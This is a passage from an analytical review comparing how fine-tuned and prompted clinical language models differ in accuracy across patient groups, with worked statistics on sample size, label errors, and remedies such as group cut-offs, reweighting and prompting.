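The American training set contained no Pakistani patients, so lowering the average training loss did not require a model to handle their notes well. When trained only on Pakistani notes, every model improved by at least 0.12. About 120 notes were enough to recover much of the lost performance.

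Prompting also did well on the Pakistani notes. With no local training, GPT-3.5 had an F1 score of 0.91, higher than any fine-tuned model. But the scores may not be comparable. GPT-3.5's published sensitivity is identical to its accuracy in all four tests of this kind, which suggests that the researchers averaged its results over words differently. Its accuracy was 91%, lower than the 93% to 95% of the locally trained models. Accuracy is a lenient measure because it also counts unimportant words correctly left unmarked.

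Hasheminasab and colleagues compared hospitals in two countries and found that local training can narrow a gap between populations. They did not compare groups of patients within one hospital, so we can't tell from their results whether women, children or poorer patients in Pakistan benefited as much as other patients.

The benefit of fine-tuning may also be limited to notes like those used in training. The Pakistani-trained models scored only 0.42 to 0.62 on American notes. *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* reports a similar fall within the United States. After fine-tuning on notes from obstetrics and gynaecology, GatorTron scored 0.96 on similar notes and 0.71 on MIMIC-IV, and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters fell from 0.95 to 0.49. A prompted medical model with 70 billion parameters fell less, from 0.91 to 0.72. A hospital that buys a fine-tuned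 model from elsewhere may therefore lose most of the advantage over prompting.

### When to expect each effect

Associations learned in medical pretraining should matter most when the note doesn't clearly determine the label. If a note states that a patient has no car, a learned association between transport problems and men is unlikely to change the label. The same association could change a borderline prediction when the model has to predict a diagnosis from a short first note. Fine-tuning can correct such associations, but only if the labelled notes include enough patients who don't fit them.

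Fine-tuning is more likely to widen a gap when a group's notes use words differently or describe a different mix of conditions, and the training set has too few of those notes for the model to learn the difference. This may be why Zhu and colleagues found that fine-tuning only occasionally created or worsened gaps. Fine-tuning is more likely to narrow a gap when the badly served patients supply much of the training data, as in Pakistan.

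Local training can also help every group and still widen a gap between groups if it raises sensitivity most for the patients who supply most of the notes. A larger model can have the same effect.

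## Whether small samples and faulty labels could explain the findings

Many of the published gaps were measured on a few dozen patients, and a different few dozen could easily have given different results. The reference labels may also be wrong, and a model that repeats the annotators' mistakes is marked correct. Either problem could make one type of model look fairer than it is.

### Chance in a single gap

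Suppose a model's true sensitivity in a group is *p* and researchers measure it on *n* positive notes. The result varies from one sample of notes to the next, typically by about one standard error:

standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

In the two-group transport example, sensitivity was 0.85 on 200 positive notes in group A and 0.70 on 20 in group B. The standard errors are 0.025 and 0.102, and the standard error of the gap combines them:

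√(0.025² + 0.102²) = 0.106

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The gap of 0.15 therefore has an interval of about −0.06 to 0.36, so the model could be much worse for group B or slightly better. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from group B, so adding notes from group A would hardly reduce it.

The same formula, applied to the studies' published counts and percentages, gives rough intervals for some of the gaps in earlier sections. The studies did not report these intervals.

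| Study | Model and measure | Groups | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodman-Meza and colleagues | Prompted Llama 3.3, sensitivity for injecting drug use | Under 52, 52 or over | 0.35 | 0.16 to 0.54 |
| Sakib and colleagues | Prompted Llama 70B, false positives in alcohol notes | Men, women | 0.17 | 0.00 to 0.35 |
| Sakib and colleagues | Fine-tuned Llama 8B, false positives in alcohol notes | Men, women | 0.15 | −0.01 to 0.30 |

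The age gap in the first row is too large to be chance alone. The other two rows compare a prompted model with a fine-tuned one. The two models' gaps differ by only 0.03, and each gap is uncertain by more than 0.15, so the comparison doesn't show that either model is fairer.

These intervals are too narrow if some patients contributed several notes.

### The largest of several gaps

Studies with more than two groups often report only the largest gap, which is above zero even when a model treats every group the same. Chance makes each group's measured sensitivity a little too high or too low, and the largest gap is between the groups with the most extreme errors. If a model's true sensitivity were 0.85 in every group and each group had 100 positive notes, the average difference between the highest and lowest measured sensitivities would be about 0.04 with two groups, 0.08 with five and 0.11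 with ten.

Sample size matters for the strongest evidence in favour of prompting. Chen and colleagues had 5,043 sentences, of which 69 were stigmatising sentences about Asian patients. Each test set held 1,000 sentences, so it would have included about 14 of the 69. With 14 sentences, the standard error is 0.08 at the fine-tuned models' average sensitivity of 0.89, and 0.10 at the average of 0.85 for models prompted without examples. With all 69, both standard errors fall to about 0.04.

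The first two rows below estimate the average gap that chance alone would produce if a model's true sensitivity were 0.89 for every group. These estimates use the published sentence counts and the paper's gap measures, but they are not results from the paper.

| Sensitivity gap | Sex | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone, one test set | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Chance alone, every sentence counted once | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
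| Fine-tuned models, published average | 0.037 | 0.077 | 0.046 |
| Models prompted without examples, published average | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

The first row is the right comparison if the researchers found the largest gap in each of their ten random splits and then averaged the ten gaps. The second row is closer if they averaged each group's sensitivity over the splits before finding the largest gap. The main text doesn't explain which method they used, and it gives no confidence intervals for the gaps. Ten splits don't provide ten times the evidence, because they all draw on the same 69 sentences. The supplement lists results by subgroup, which are worth checking before relying on these gaps.

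On either assumption, the fine-tuned models' race gap is no larger than chance would produce. Their age gap is about two to four times the chance level, partly because even the smallest age group has 303 stigmatising sentences, which keeps the chance level low. The sex gap is also above the chance level, but only slightly if the first row applies. If the researchers scored the fine-tuned models on the opposite class, as some of their accuracy figures suggest, the sample for Asian patients is 56 neutral sentences, and the race gap is no more convincing as evidence of bias.

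The prompted models' race gaps, by contrast, look too small. All 20 published figures are 0.015 or less, and with 69 sentences a single extra miss changes sensitivity by 0.014. If a model prompted without examples treated all groups equally, its sensitivity for Asian patients would be that close to the median only about a quarter of the time, and its sensitivity for the other groups would have to be that close too. The 20 results come from the same sentences, so they aren't independent. Still, equal treatment doesn't fully explain gaps this small. The pooling method may have smoothed them, or the figures may contain a mistake. If pooling smoothed the gaps for both types of model, the fine-tuned models' race gap would be more convincing than the table suggests.

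The gaps also changed between versions of the paper, although the number of sentences stayed the same. In the version that Chen and colleagues submitted in November 2024, the largest sensitivity gaps among the fine-tuned models were 0.062 for sex, 0.136 for age and 0.055 for race. In the published version, they were 0.051, 0.108 and 0.064. These changes of 0.009 to 0.028 are about as large as the prompted models' entire gaps, or larger. Age had the largest gap in both versions.

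So this dataset reasonably supports the claim that fine-tuned models treated age groups less evenly, but not the same claim about race, at least until it is clear how the pooling was done.

### How many notes a comparison needs

Zhu and colleagues tested models on discharge summaries from 200 patients, of whom only 17 died. If nine of those were men and eight were women, and a model found 80% of the deaths in each group, the measured gap between men and women would have a margin of error of 38 percentage points. For the 53 readmissions, the margin would be about 22 points. If one model appeared fairer than another by less than these margins, the result could easily reverse with another 200 patients.

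The researchers had many more records available, with 10,200 patients across the training, validation and test sets, of whom 842 died. They could have tested on every patient through cross-validation, which trains a model several times and leaves out a different part of the data for testing each time. That would have reduced the margin of error for deaths to about 0.05. The prompted models needed no training, so testing them on every patient would have taken only more computing time.

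Researchers can estimate the number of positive notes needed in each group before they begin:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*_A(1 − *p*_A) + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B)] / (*p*_A − *p*_B)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists.

| Sensitivity in A and B | Gap | Positive notes needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 and 0.70 | 0.15 | About 120 |
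| 0.85 and 0.75 | 0.10 | About 250 |
| 0.85 and 0.80 | 0.05 | About 900 |

If only one note in ten mentions a transport problem, finding 900 positive notes in each group means labelling about 9,000 notes per group. If group A is very large, group B needs fewer positive notes, but still about 500. Finding 500 stigmatising sentences about Asian patients, at the rate in the dataset used by Chen and colleagues, would mean labelling about 36,500 sentences. Selecting extra notes from the smaller groups would require far less labelling, and it doesn't distort sensitivity within a group as long as the selection is random within that group.

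Comparing two models means estimating the difference between their gaps. If both models read the same notes, the notes on which they agree cancel out. If exactly one of the two models finds the problem in 10% of the positive notes, detecting a difference of 0.05 between their gaps would take about 630 positive notes per group. If they disagree on 20%, it would take about 1,250. None of the direct comparisons between fine-tuned and prompted models had close to this many positive notes in its smallest racial group.

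Small numbers also affect the training of a fine-tuned model. Guellil, Andres and colleagues (2026), in *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries*, fine-tuned BERT-type models to find 12 conditions of old age in 2,040 Scottish summaries. Rare categories had lower and less stable scores than common ones such as falls and delirium. If a group has few positive notes, a fine-tuned model's true sensitivity for that group may therefore be lower, and the measurement of it less certain. More test notes would make the measurement more certain but would not raise the sensitivity. For a model prompted without examples, small numbers affect only the measurement.

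### Models that learn the annotators' mistakes

A larger sample doesn't correct for labels that are wrong in the same way throughout. If annotators regularly overlook a phrase, a model fine-tuned on their labels learns to overlook it too. The same annotators usually label the test notes, so the model's mistake is scored as correct.

Suppose 100 notes in each group truly mention a transport problem. In group A, all 100 mentions are explicit. In group B, 80 are explicit, and the other 20 use the phrase "relies on church van", which the annotators don't recognise as a transport problem. A fine-tuned model finds 95% of the explicit mentions and has learned to ignore the church van phrase. A prompted model finds 90% of the explicit mentions and 16 of the 20 notes with that phrase.

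| Measure | Fine-tuned | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity against the labels, group A | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Sensitivity against the labels, group B | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| True sensitivity, group A | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| True sensitivity, group B | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Van notes counted as false positives | 0 | 16 |

When scored against the faulty labels, the fine-tuned model is more accurate than the prompted model and shows no gap between groups. Its actual gap is 0.19, compared with 0.02 for the prompted model. The prompted model appears to raise more false alarms in group B, but all 16 of the extra alarms are correct.

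Fine-tuning has this advantage only if the labeling errors follow a pattern in the text. If annotators make mistakes at random, a model can't learn which notes they got wrong, and both types of model lose accuracy. A prompted model can also make the same errors as the annotators, for example if the prompt repeats guidelines that leave out lifts from other people.

Faulty labels of this kind can't easily explain Chen and colleagues' result, because they should have made the gaps between groups look smaller in the fine-tuned models, and those models had the larger gaps. The labels also seem consistent. Two members of a team of one clinician and two research assistants independently labelled each sentence, and their average agreement (Cohen's kappa) was above 0.9. But because all three were trained on the same framework, they could all have missed a phrase that patients from one group would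 find insulting.

Faulty reference labels don't affect the flip rates reported by Guevara and colleagues, because flip rates don't depend on those labels. But they can affect the F1 scores, because the fine-tuned models learned from labels that followed the same guidelines as the test labels.

### Opioid misuse that a questionnaire missed

Reviewers can estimate how many apparent errors are really faulty labels by rereading the cases where the model and the label disagree. Afshar, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier*, did this for 56,227 hospital stays at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago. They had trained their classifier, a convolutional network (a small type of model trained for one task), at another hospital. The reference labels came from patients' answers to a drug-use questionnaire, which identified opioid misuse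 in 628 stays.

The classifier and the questionnaire disagreed on 1,091 stays. In 1,081 of these, the classifier flagged misuse and the questionnaire did not. After reading the charts, a trained reviewer judged 533 of these apparent false positives to be at least probable misuse. Afshar and colleagues concluded that patients had under-reported their drug use. Patients may be reluctant to admit stigmatised behaviour in a screening interview, and some are more open with the team treating them.

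The effect on measured performance could be large. The published counts imply that about 36% of the classifier's flags were correct according to the questionnaire. If all 533 disputed cases were real, the figure would be about 68%. However, the reviewer called only 99 cases definite and 21 highly probable, and if only those were real, the figure would be 43%. The other 413 were "probable", a category that included patients with a history of misuse but no sign of it during the current stay. The questionnaire began by asking about the past year, so some of those patients may have answered truthfully.

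The review also can't show how many cases the classifier missed, because the reviewer read charts only where the two sources disagreed. If a patient hid their drug use from everyone, neither source would record it.

Under-reporting would create a false gap between groups if some patients, such as parents afraid of losing custody, had more reason than others to hide their drug use. The classifier would seem to raise more false alarms about these patients even if it read every note correctly. A model fine-tuned on the questionnaire answers would partly learn not to flag them, and so would look fairer.

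### Notes that describe patients unequally

Careful annotation can't correct a note that was unfair when the clinician wrote it. In *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease*, Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues (2026) searched 39,871 notes from the University of Chicago for seven words, including "refuse", "noncompliant" and "angry", and used software to check whether each word described the patient in context. Sickle cell disease is an inherited blood disorder that causes severe pain, and 99% of the patients with it in this study were Black.

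| Patients | Notes with a negative descriptor |
|---|---|
| Sickle cell disease | 15% |
| Opioid use disorder, no sickle cell disease | 14% |
| Black, no sickle cell disease | 7% |
| Chronic pain, no sickle cell disease | 7% |
| Not Black, with none of these conditions | 3% |

After adjustment for age, sex, insurance, other illnesses and similar factors, patients with sickle cell disease had 2.5 times the odds of a negative descriptor compared with other Black patients (95% interval 1.6 to 3.7), and about the same odds as patients with opioid use disorder. Wesevich and colleagues suggest that clinicians' bias against patients with sickle cell disease may have more to do with opioid use than with race or chronic pain.

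The choice of words may exaggerate the differences somewhat. The researchers started with 15 words and dropped eight, including "hysterical" and "combative", that were absent or rare in the notes on sickle cell disease but may have been more common in other patients' notes. The software that found the words could also have made more mistakes in some groups than in others. But neither problem seems likely to explain a fivefold difference between the top and bottom rows.

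Negative descriptors are more common for some patient groups than others, which affects the comparison of models partly because precision depends on prevalence. A detector of negative descriptors with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05 in every group would have a precision of 0.76 in a group where the prevalence is 15% and 0.36 in a group where it is 3%.

The other problem is that an audit can't detect what the notes leave out if it uses the notes as its reference. Suppose a patient misses appointments because she has no car, and her doctor writes only "noncompliant". An annotator correctly finds no mention of transport, and so do both types of model. The audit counts no errors, but the social worker never phones her. If clinicians write "noncompliant" more often about some groups, those groups are harmed more, whichever model the hospital chooses.

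### Whether model-made labels change conclusions about inequity

Researchers also use extracted labels to study inequity in care, so errors in the labels could hide a real difference or create a false one. Flatiron Health, an American company that compiles cancer records for research, tested this with its own data. *Assessing Bias in LLM-Extracted Real-World Data* (Mbah, Ho and colleagues, November 2025) compared two cohorts of women with a common type of metastatic breast cancer. Large language models had extracted the clinical details for one cohort of 25,055 patients, and people had extracted them for the other, of 8,530.

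The researchers asked who received biomarker tests, which help doctors choose a treatment, and who lived longer. They reported hazard ratios, which compare how quickly an event happens in two groups. A ratio of 0.89 for testing means that Black patients received tests at 89% of the rate for white patients.

| Comparison | Model-extracted (95% interval) | Human-extracted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
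| Testing, Black and white patients | 0.89 (0.84–0.93) | 0.91 (0.83–0.99) |
| Testing, most and least affluent areas | 1.23 (1.17–1.29) | 1.28 (1.17–1.40) |
| Death, Black and white patients | 1.27 (1.19–1.36) | 1.34 (1.21–1.48) |
| Death, highest- and lowest-income areas | 0.75 (0.70–0.80) | 0.77 (0.69–0.86) |
| Death, rural areas | 1.14 (1.08–1.21) | 1.13 (1.02–1.26) |
| Death, predominantly Black areas | 1.33 (1.24–1.43) | 1.38 (1.21–1.57) |

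Both sets of labels lead to the same conclusions about who gets tested less and who dies sooner. The model-extracted ratios are closer to 1 in three rows and further from it in the other three, so extraction errors do not appear to have consistently hidden inequity. Ojemann and colleagues reported a similar result in epilepsy, where a prompted model reproduced most of the differences between groups found with a fine-tuned model.

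Mbah and colleagues conclude that the results indicate "model fairness", which is a stronger claim than the comparison supports. If doctors tested Black and white patients equally often, but a model found 95% of the tests in white patients' records and 90% of those in Black patients' records, the extracted data would show Black patients receiving about 5% fewer tests. In the Flatiron results, the model-extracted ratio for testing is about 2% lower than the human-extracted ratio. If the cohorts contained different patients, the published intervals are compatible with a difference from 12% lower to 8% higher, so the comparison could have missed a gap of five percentage points in extraction.

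The survival results may be an even weaker test. The abstract doesn't list the details the models extracted, and if dates of death came from another source, extraction errors would have had little effect on those results. A more direct test would compare the models' extractions with people's extractions from the same patients' records, and measure the models' sensitivity in each group.

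## How gaps can be reduced in each type of model

A hospital's options for reducing a subgroup gap depend on the kind of model it uses. A small fine-tuned model returns a probability, so the hospital can move the cut-off. It can also change the training data and retrain the model. A large prompted model often returns only a word. The hospital can rewrite the model's instructions, add examples, try to get a score from it or, if the developer allows, train it further.

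### A lower cut-off for one group

In the two-group transport example, a cut-off of 0.50 gave a sensitivity of 0.85 in group A and 0.70 in group B. Suppose that three of the six problems missed in group B scored between 0.35 and 0.50, and so did nine of the group's notes without a problem. Lowering group B's cut-off to 0.35 would close the gap. The table compares this with two other changes, again with invented figures:

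| Cut-off, A and B | Sensitivity, A and B | False positive rate, A and B | Problems found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.85 and 0.70 | 0.05 and 0.05 | 184 | 49 |
| 0.50 and 0.35 | 0.85 and 0.85 | 0.05 and 0.10 | 187 | 58 |
| 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.92 and 0.85 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 201 | 98 |
| 0.65 and 0.50 | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.03 and 0.05 | 154 | 33 |

If the hospital lowers the cut-off for group B alone, it finds three more problems but also gets nine more false alarms, and precision in group B falls from 0.61 to 0.49. The two groups then have equal sensitivity but different false positive rates, so the model meets equal opportunity but not equalised odds. Raising group A's cut-off to 0.65 instead would also make sensitivity equal, but the hospital would miss 30 more problems in group A and find no more in group B.

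Afshar and colleagues published real figures for their opioid misuse classifier. Sensitivity was 0.78 and precision 0.72 at a cut-off of 0.50, compared with 0.86 and 0.67 at 0.35. For every 100 true cases, the lower cut-off therefore finds eight more and adds about 12 false alarms. (These figures are probably for a recalibrated version, since the counts from the team's chart review implied a precision of only 36% against the questionnaire.)

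### An opioid classifier that missed more Black patients

*Bias and fairness assessment of a natural language processing opioid misuse classifier* (2021) is an early clinical example of correcting a gap after training. It audited what appears to be the same classifier, using records from two health systems. The classifier missed 32% of cases among Black patients and 17% among white patients. Recalibrating the scores removed the gap with little change in the other error rates. Recalibration adjusts a group's scores, and raising every score in a group changes the labels in the same way as lowering that group's cut-off.

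The Black patients whose misuse the classifier missed had higher risk scores for death and readmission than the white patients it missed. They also had a higher risk score for death than the Black patients whose misuse it found, so the gap affected some of the people who most needed attention. The most influential terms, such as "heroin" and "substance abuse", were similar across groups, so the classifier may have applied much the same rule to everyone and missed more Black patients because their notes used those terms less often.

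Audits of this kind are still uncommon, according to *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management*, a September 2026 review.

### Notes about gender-expansive patients

Xue and colleagues applied group cut-offs to detectors of stigmatising language. They compared 366 MIMIC-IV notes about gender-expansive patients (including transgender and nonbinary people) with 388 notes about other patients. Annotators counted misgendering, such as calling a transgender woman "he", as stigmatising. They found stigmatising language in 62% of the first set and 26% of the second.

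The team adjusted four fine-tuned models: BERT, ClinicalBERT, Longformer (which can read longer notes) and a Longformer with extra stages of training on related material. They did not test a large prompted model. The published rates imply that, at the usual cut-off of 0.50, BERT wrongly flagged 14 of 27 neutral notes about gender-expansive patients, compared with 5 of 59 about other patients. BERT may have learned that notes about gender-expansive patients usually had the label.

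The researchers then searched for a cut-off for each group that, together, reduced the gap in false positive rates without losing much accuracy. They prioritized false positives because the tool is meant for auditing, where uneven false alarms would put some patients' notes under more scrutiny than others'. For the Longformer with extra training, the false positive gap fell from 15.8 to 6.7 percentage points and the sensitivity gap fell from 7.2 points to nearly zero. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 82.8% to 83.4%. BERT and ClinicalBERT lost more accuracy when adjusted.

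The test set had only 151 notes, so it is possible to work out the counts behind these percentages:

| Measure | Gender-expansive, before | After | Other patients, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stigmatising notes found | 35 of 45 | 36 of 45 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Neutral notes flagged | 7 of 27 | 5 of 27 | 6 of 59 | 7 of 59 |
| Precision | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Xue and colleagues report precision of 0.83 and 0.74, which matches the counts before the adjustment. The counts after it imply that the precision gap roughly doubled, from 0.09 to 0.18. Some conflict of this kind is expected when a label is much more common in one group.

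But new cut-offs alone can't have produced the "after" columns. Lowering a cut-off can only add flags and raising it can only remove them, so correct flags and false alarms in a group can't move in opposite directions, but here they do in both groups. The adjusted figures may come from a different training run or contain a mistake.

The results without misgendering don't have this problem. The false positive gap fell from 3.7 to 3.0 points and the sensitivity gap from 1.1 to 0.7, with accuracy unchanged at 88.1%. Judging by the counts, the model made one fewer false alarm and missed one more stigmatising note in each group. This is a very small change, and part of the narrowing came from detecting fewer stigmatising notes.

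### Changing the training data

A hospital can also give a group's examples more weight during training:

weighted loss = Σ (w_g × n_g × L_g) / Σ (w_g × n_g)

Here *w_g* is the weight for group *g*, *n_g* is its number of examples and *L_g* is its average loss. This weighting requires the patient's group only during training, whereas a separate cut-off for each group also requires it when the model makes predictions.

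Reweighting has a limited effect when the model can't tell two uses of a phrase apart. In the earlier example, "family drives him" meant a transport problem in 20% of group A's 900 sentences and 70% of group B's 100. Group B's sentences would need more than 13.5 times the weight of group A's to push the probability the model assigns to both groups above 0.50. The model would then label every sentence positive, which would cut group B's error rate from 70% to 30% but raise group A's from 20% to 80%.

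*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, a study of opioid treatment published in August 2026, found a similar drawback in models that don't read text. Reweighting and group-specific cut-offs narrowed gaps, but often by increasing errors in one group.

Labelling more examples narrows only some gaps. *Supervised Natural Language Processing Classification of Violent Death Narratives* fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on between 100 and 2,000 examples. For deaths involving police action, the F1 gap between men and women was 0.25 with 100 examples, 0.34 with 500 and 0.17 with 2,000. For drive-by shootings, the gap between Black and white victims was about 0.15 with both 100 and 2,000 examples, although F1 rose by about 0.35 in each group. Part of that gap may reflect differences in how common such shootings were in each group.

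### Instructions and examples for a prompted model

Asking a model to be fair is the simplest remedy, but it does not work reliably. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model–Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting*, Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025) tested several prompts on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model predicted deaths in hospital from structured measurements, not notes, taken on the first day in intensive care. The test set had 13,546 patients from MIMIC-IV.

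One prompt included an instruction not to base predictions on age, sex or ethnicity. Another added a request for step-by-step reasoning. The team's own method, case-based prompting, adds an earlier case similar to the current patient's that the model got wrong, and gives the correct outcome. The cases come from a library of about 400. For about 30% of patients, no case is similar enough and the model gets an ordinary prompt.

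The table shows the percentage of deaths that the model missed in each group:

| Groups | Ordinary prompt | Fairness instruction | Step-by-step reasoning | Case-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 30.6 and 22.3 | 33.6 and 26.7 | 24.2 and 20.7 | 25.9 and 25.6 |
| White and Black | 25.1 and 19.3 | 30.9 and 23.5 | 22.1 and 17.5 | 25.3 and 24.8 |
| White and Asian | 25.1 and 24.3 | 30.9 and 27.8 | 22.1 and 21.7 | 25.3 and 22.2 |
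| White and other races | 25.1 and 33.6 | 30.9 and 33.2 | 22.1 and 25.7 | 25.3 and 27.5 |
| Aged 18–59 and 60 or over | 14.3 and 32.3 | 19.1 and 35.5 | 11.9 and 27.2 | 17.0 and 29.6 |

The fairness instruction raised the share of missed deaths in every group except patients of other races, for whom it hardly changed. It also widened the gap between white and Black patients from 5.8 to 7.4 points. Case-based prompting cut that gap to 0.5 points, the gap between men and women from 8.3 to 0.3, and the age gap from 18.0 to 12.6. It widened the gap between white and Asian patients from 0.8 to 3.1, but the test set had only 154 Asian patients, perhaps 22 of whom died.

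The gap between white and Black patients closed because the model missed more deaths among Black patients, while missed deaths among white patients barely changed. With step-by-step reasoning, the model had larger gaps by sex, by age, and between white and Black patients, but it missed fewer deaths in every group. A hospital that chose the prompt with the smallest gaps would therefore miss more deaths than one that used step-by-step reasoning.

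These figures also conflict with the paper's overall results, which give case-based prompting a sensitivity of 0.85. At that sensitivity, the model would miss 15% of deaths, but the table shows it missing about 26% among both men and women. The gaps need confirming before anyone relies on them. The area under the ROC curve did rise, from 80.6% to 87.3%, so the added cases seem to have helped the model rank patients by risk.

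*Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tested two ways to reduce the effect of stigmatising wording in a note on a model's clinical decisions. Step-by-step reasoning also helped here, though it did not remove the effect. Telling the model to rewrite the note in neutral language first worked less well, apparently because models have trouble recognising the wording that influences them.

Another option is to withhold demographic details. In the kidney stone study, Bejan and colleagues removed race and gender from the information they had added to the prompts. This made no significant difference to either GPT model, though the reports themselves may still have mentioned the patient's sex or race. GPT-4 had shown no clear gap before the change. GPT-3.5's sensitivity was 26 points lower for non-white patients than for white patients, and the disparity remained. However, only about 19 of the 100 test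 reports came from non-white patients, so one or two patients could account for much of the gap.

### Training a large model to give the same answer

If a hospital can change a large model's weights, it can train the model to ignore demographic details. *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness* (Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti, 2024) describes an early attempt with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. A stronger "teacher" model, Gemini, first answered a medical question that gave no demographic details. The researchers then added a randomly chosen race or gender to the question and had the smaller model answer it twice. They labeled the answer closer in meaning to the teacher's as the preferred one.

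They collected about 1,500 questions and used LoRA to train each model on the pairs of answers, with this loss:

loss = −log σ(a − b − γ)

Here *a* and *b* are the model's average log-probabilities per token for the preferred and rejected answers, multiplied by a constant, and γ is the margin by which *a* should exceed *b*. Training therefore makes answers like the teacher's more likely, even when the question mentions race or gender.

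The largest differences between demographic groups shrank for all four models, both on pain treatment and on referrals and scans. Accuracy on 500 biomedical questions did not fall much. The method worked almost as well when each model was its own teacher, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on copying a fairer model.

Poulain and colleagues tested their training method on short invented cases, not on labelling real notes. The method rewards stable answers whether or not they are correct, so it may not narrow a gap in sensitivity.

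### One correction for both types of model

No study appears to have tested the same method of reducing gaps on both a small fine-tuned model and a large prompted one using clinical notes. The closest comparison is a Google study of toxic online comments, *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024), which built two classifiers from PaLM 2. The first used the model's "Yes" or "No" answer to a prompt. The second was a simple classifier trained on the model's internal representations, much like the final layer of a BERT-type model.

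To get a score from the prompted version, the researchers compared the log-probabilities of the two answers, *a* for "Yes" and *b* for "No":

p = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

If a large language model gives two labels log-probabilities of *a* = −0.4 and *b* = −1.1, the probability *p* of the first label, rescaled so that the two sum to 1, is 0.67. A hospital could use a different cut-off on this score for each patient group, as it could with a small model, if the developer makes the log-probabilities available.

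Both the prompted classifier and the trained one had higher false positive rates for comments that mentioned some religious groups. With the prompted classifier, the rate for comments that mentioned Muslims was 1.89 times the rate for those that mentioned Christians, and with the trained classifier it was 2.24 times. For comments that mentioned Jewish people, the ratios were 1.48 and 1.71. The trained classifier was more accurate overall.

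Adding "Please be as fair as possible" to the prompt, or naming the group concerned, either left the ratio high or lowered it at the cost of accuracy. A correction learned from labelled data worked better for both classifiers. It adds a second model's output to the original score:

corrected log-odds = original log-odds + correction

The log-odds of a probability *p* are log[*p* / (1 − *p*)]. A comment with a score of 0.60 has log-odds of 0.41, so a correction of −0.50 would lower its score to 0.48, just below the usual cut-off. The researchers trained the correction to give harmless comments from different groups similar scores while staying close to the original predictions. The correction reduced the gaps without a severe loss of accuracy. For the trained classifier, adding the fairness penalty during its own training generally worked even better.

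A correction learned on the smaller version of PaLM 2 also helped the larger one, though with a greater loss of accuracy. So this kind of correction can work on prompted models. The experiment doesn't show whether small or large models are easier to correct, because both classifiers used the same underlying model.

### Recording and using race or sex

Group cut-offs work only if the software knows each patient's group when it labels the note. Xue and colleagues concede that this seriously limits their method, because records of gender identity are often incomplete or wrong. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* objects more broadly to building a separate model for each group, because racial and ethnic categories overlap and have no clear boundaries, and sorting patients into them can suggest that differences are biological when they arise from people's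 circumstances. The same objection applies to separate cut-offs, which law or hospital policy may also forbid.

Group-specific cut-offs can also give identical notes different labels. With cut-offs of 0.50 for group A and 0.35 for group B, a note that scores 0.45 gets a transport label only in group B. The system would therefore fail a counterfactual test on such notes even if the model's score did not depend on race. Case-based prompting has a similar problem because it selects past cases partly by age, sex and race. In one published example, the model lowered an Asian man's predicted risk of death from 0.55 to 0.45, citing a tendency to overestimate risk in non-white patients.

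One argument for group cut-offs is that ignoring race doesn't make error rates equal, as GPT-3.5's results on kidney stones suggest. A hospital also needs demographic data to find a gap. It could use those data for audits and training but not for labelling, which both reweighting and the learned correction for PaLM 2 allow. But that correction can infer a group from words in the comment, such as "Muslim", and many clinical notes contain no such clue.

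Lowering the cut-off for everyone avoids the objection. In the transport example, using 0.35 for both groups raises group B's sensitivity to 0.85 and leaves a gap of 0.07, but it produces 98 false alarms, compared with 58 when only group B's cut-off is lowered. The extra false alarms may be acceptable when each one means an unnecessary phone call from a social worker, but they are much harder to accept when each one wrongly labels a patient as injecting drugs.
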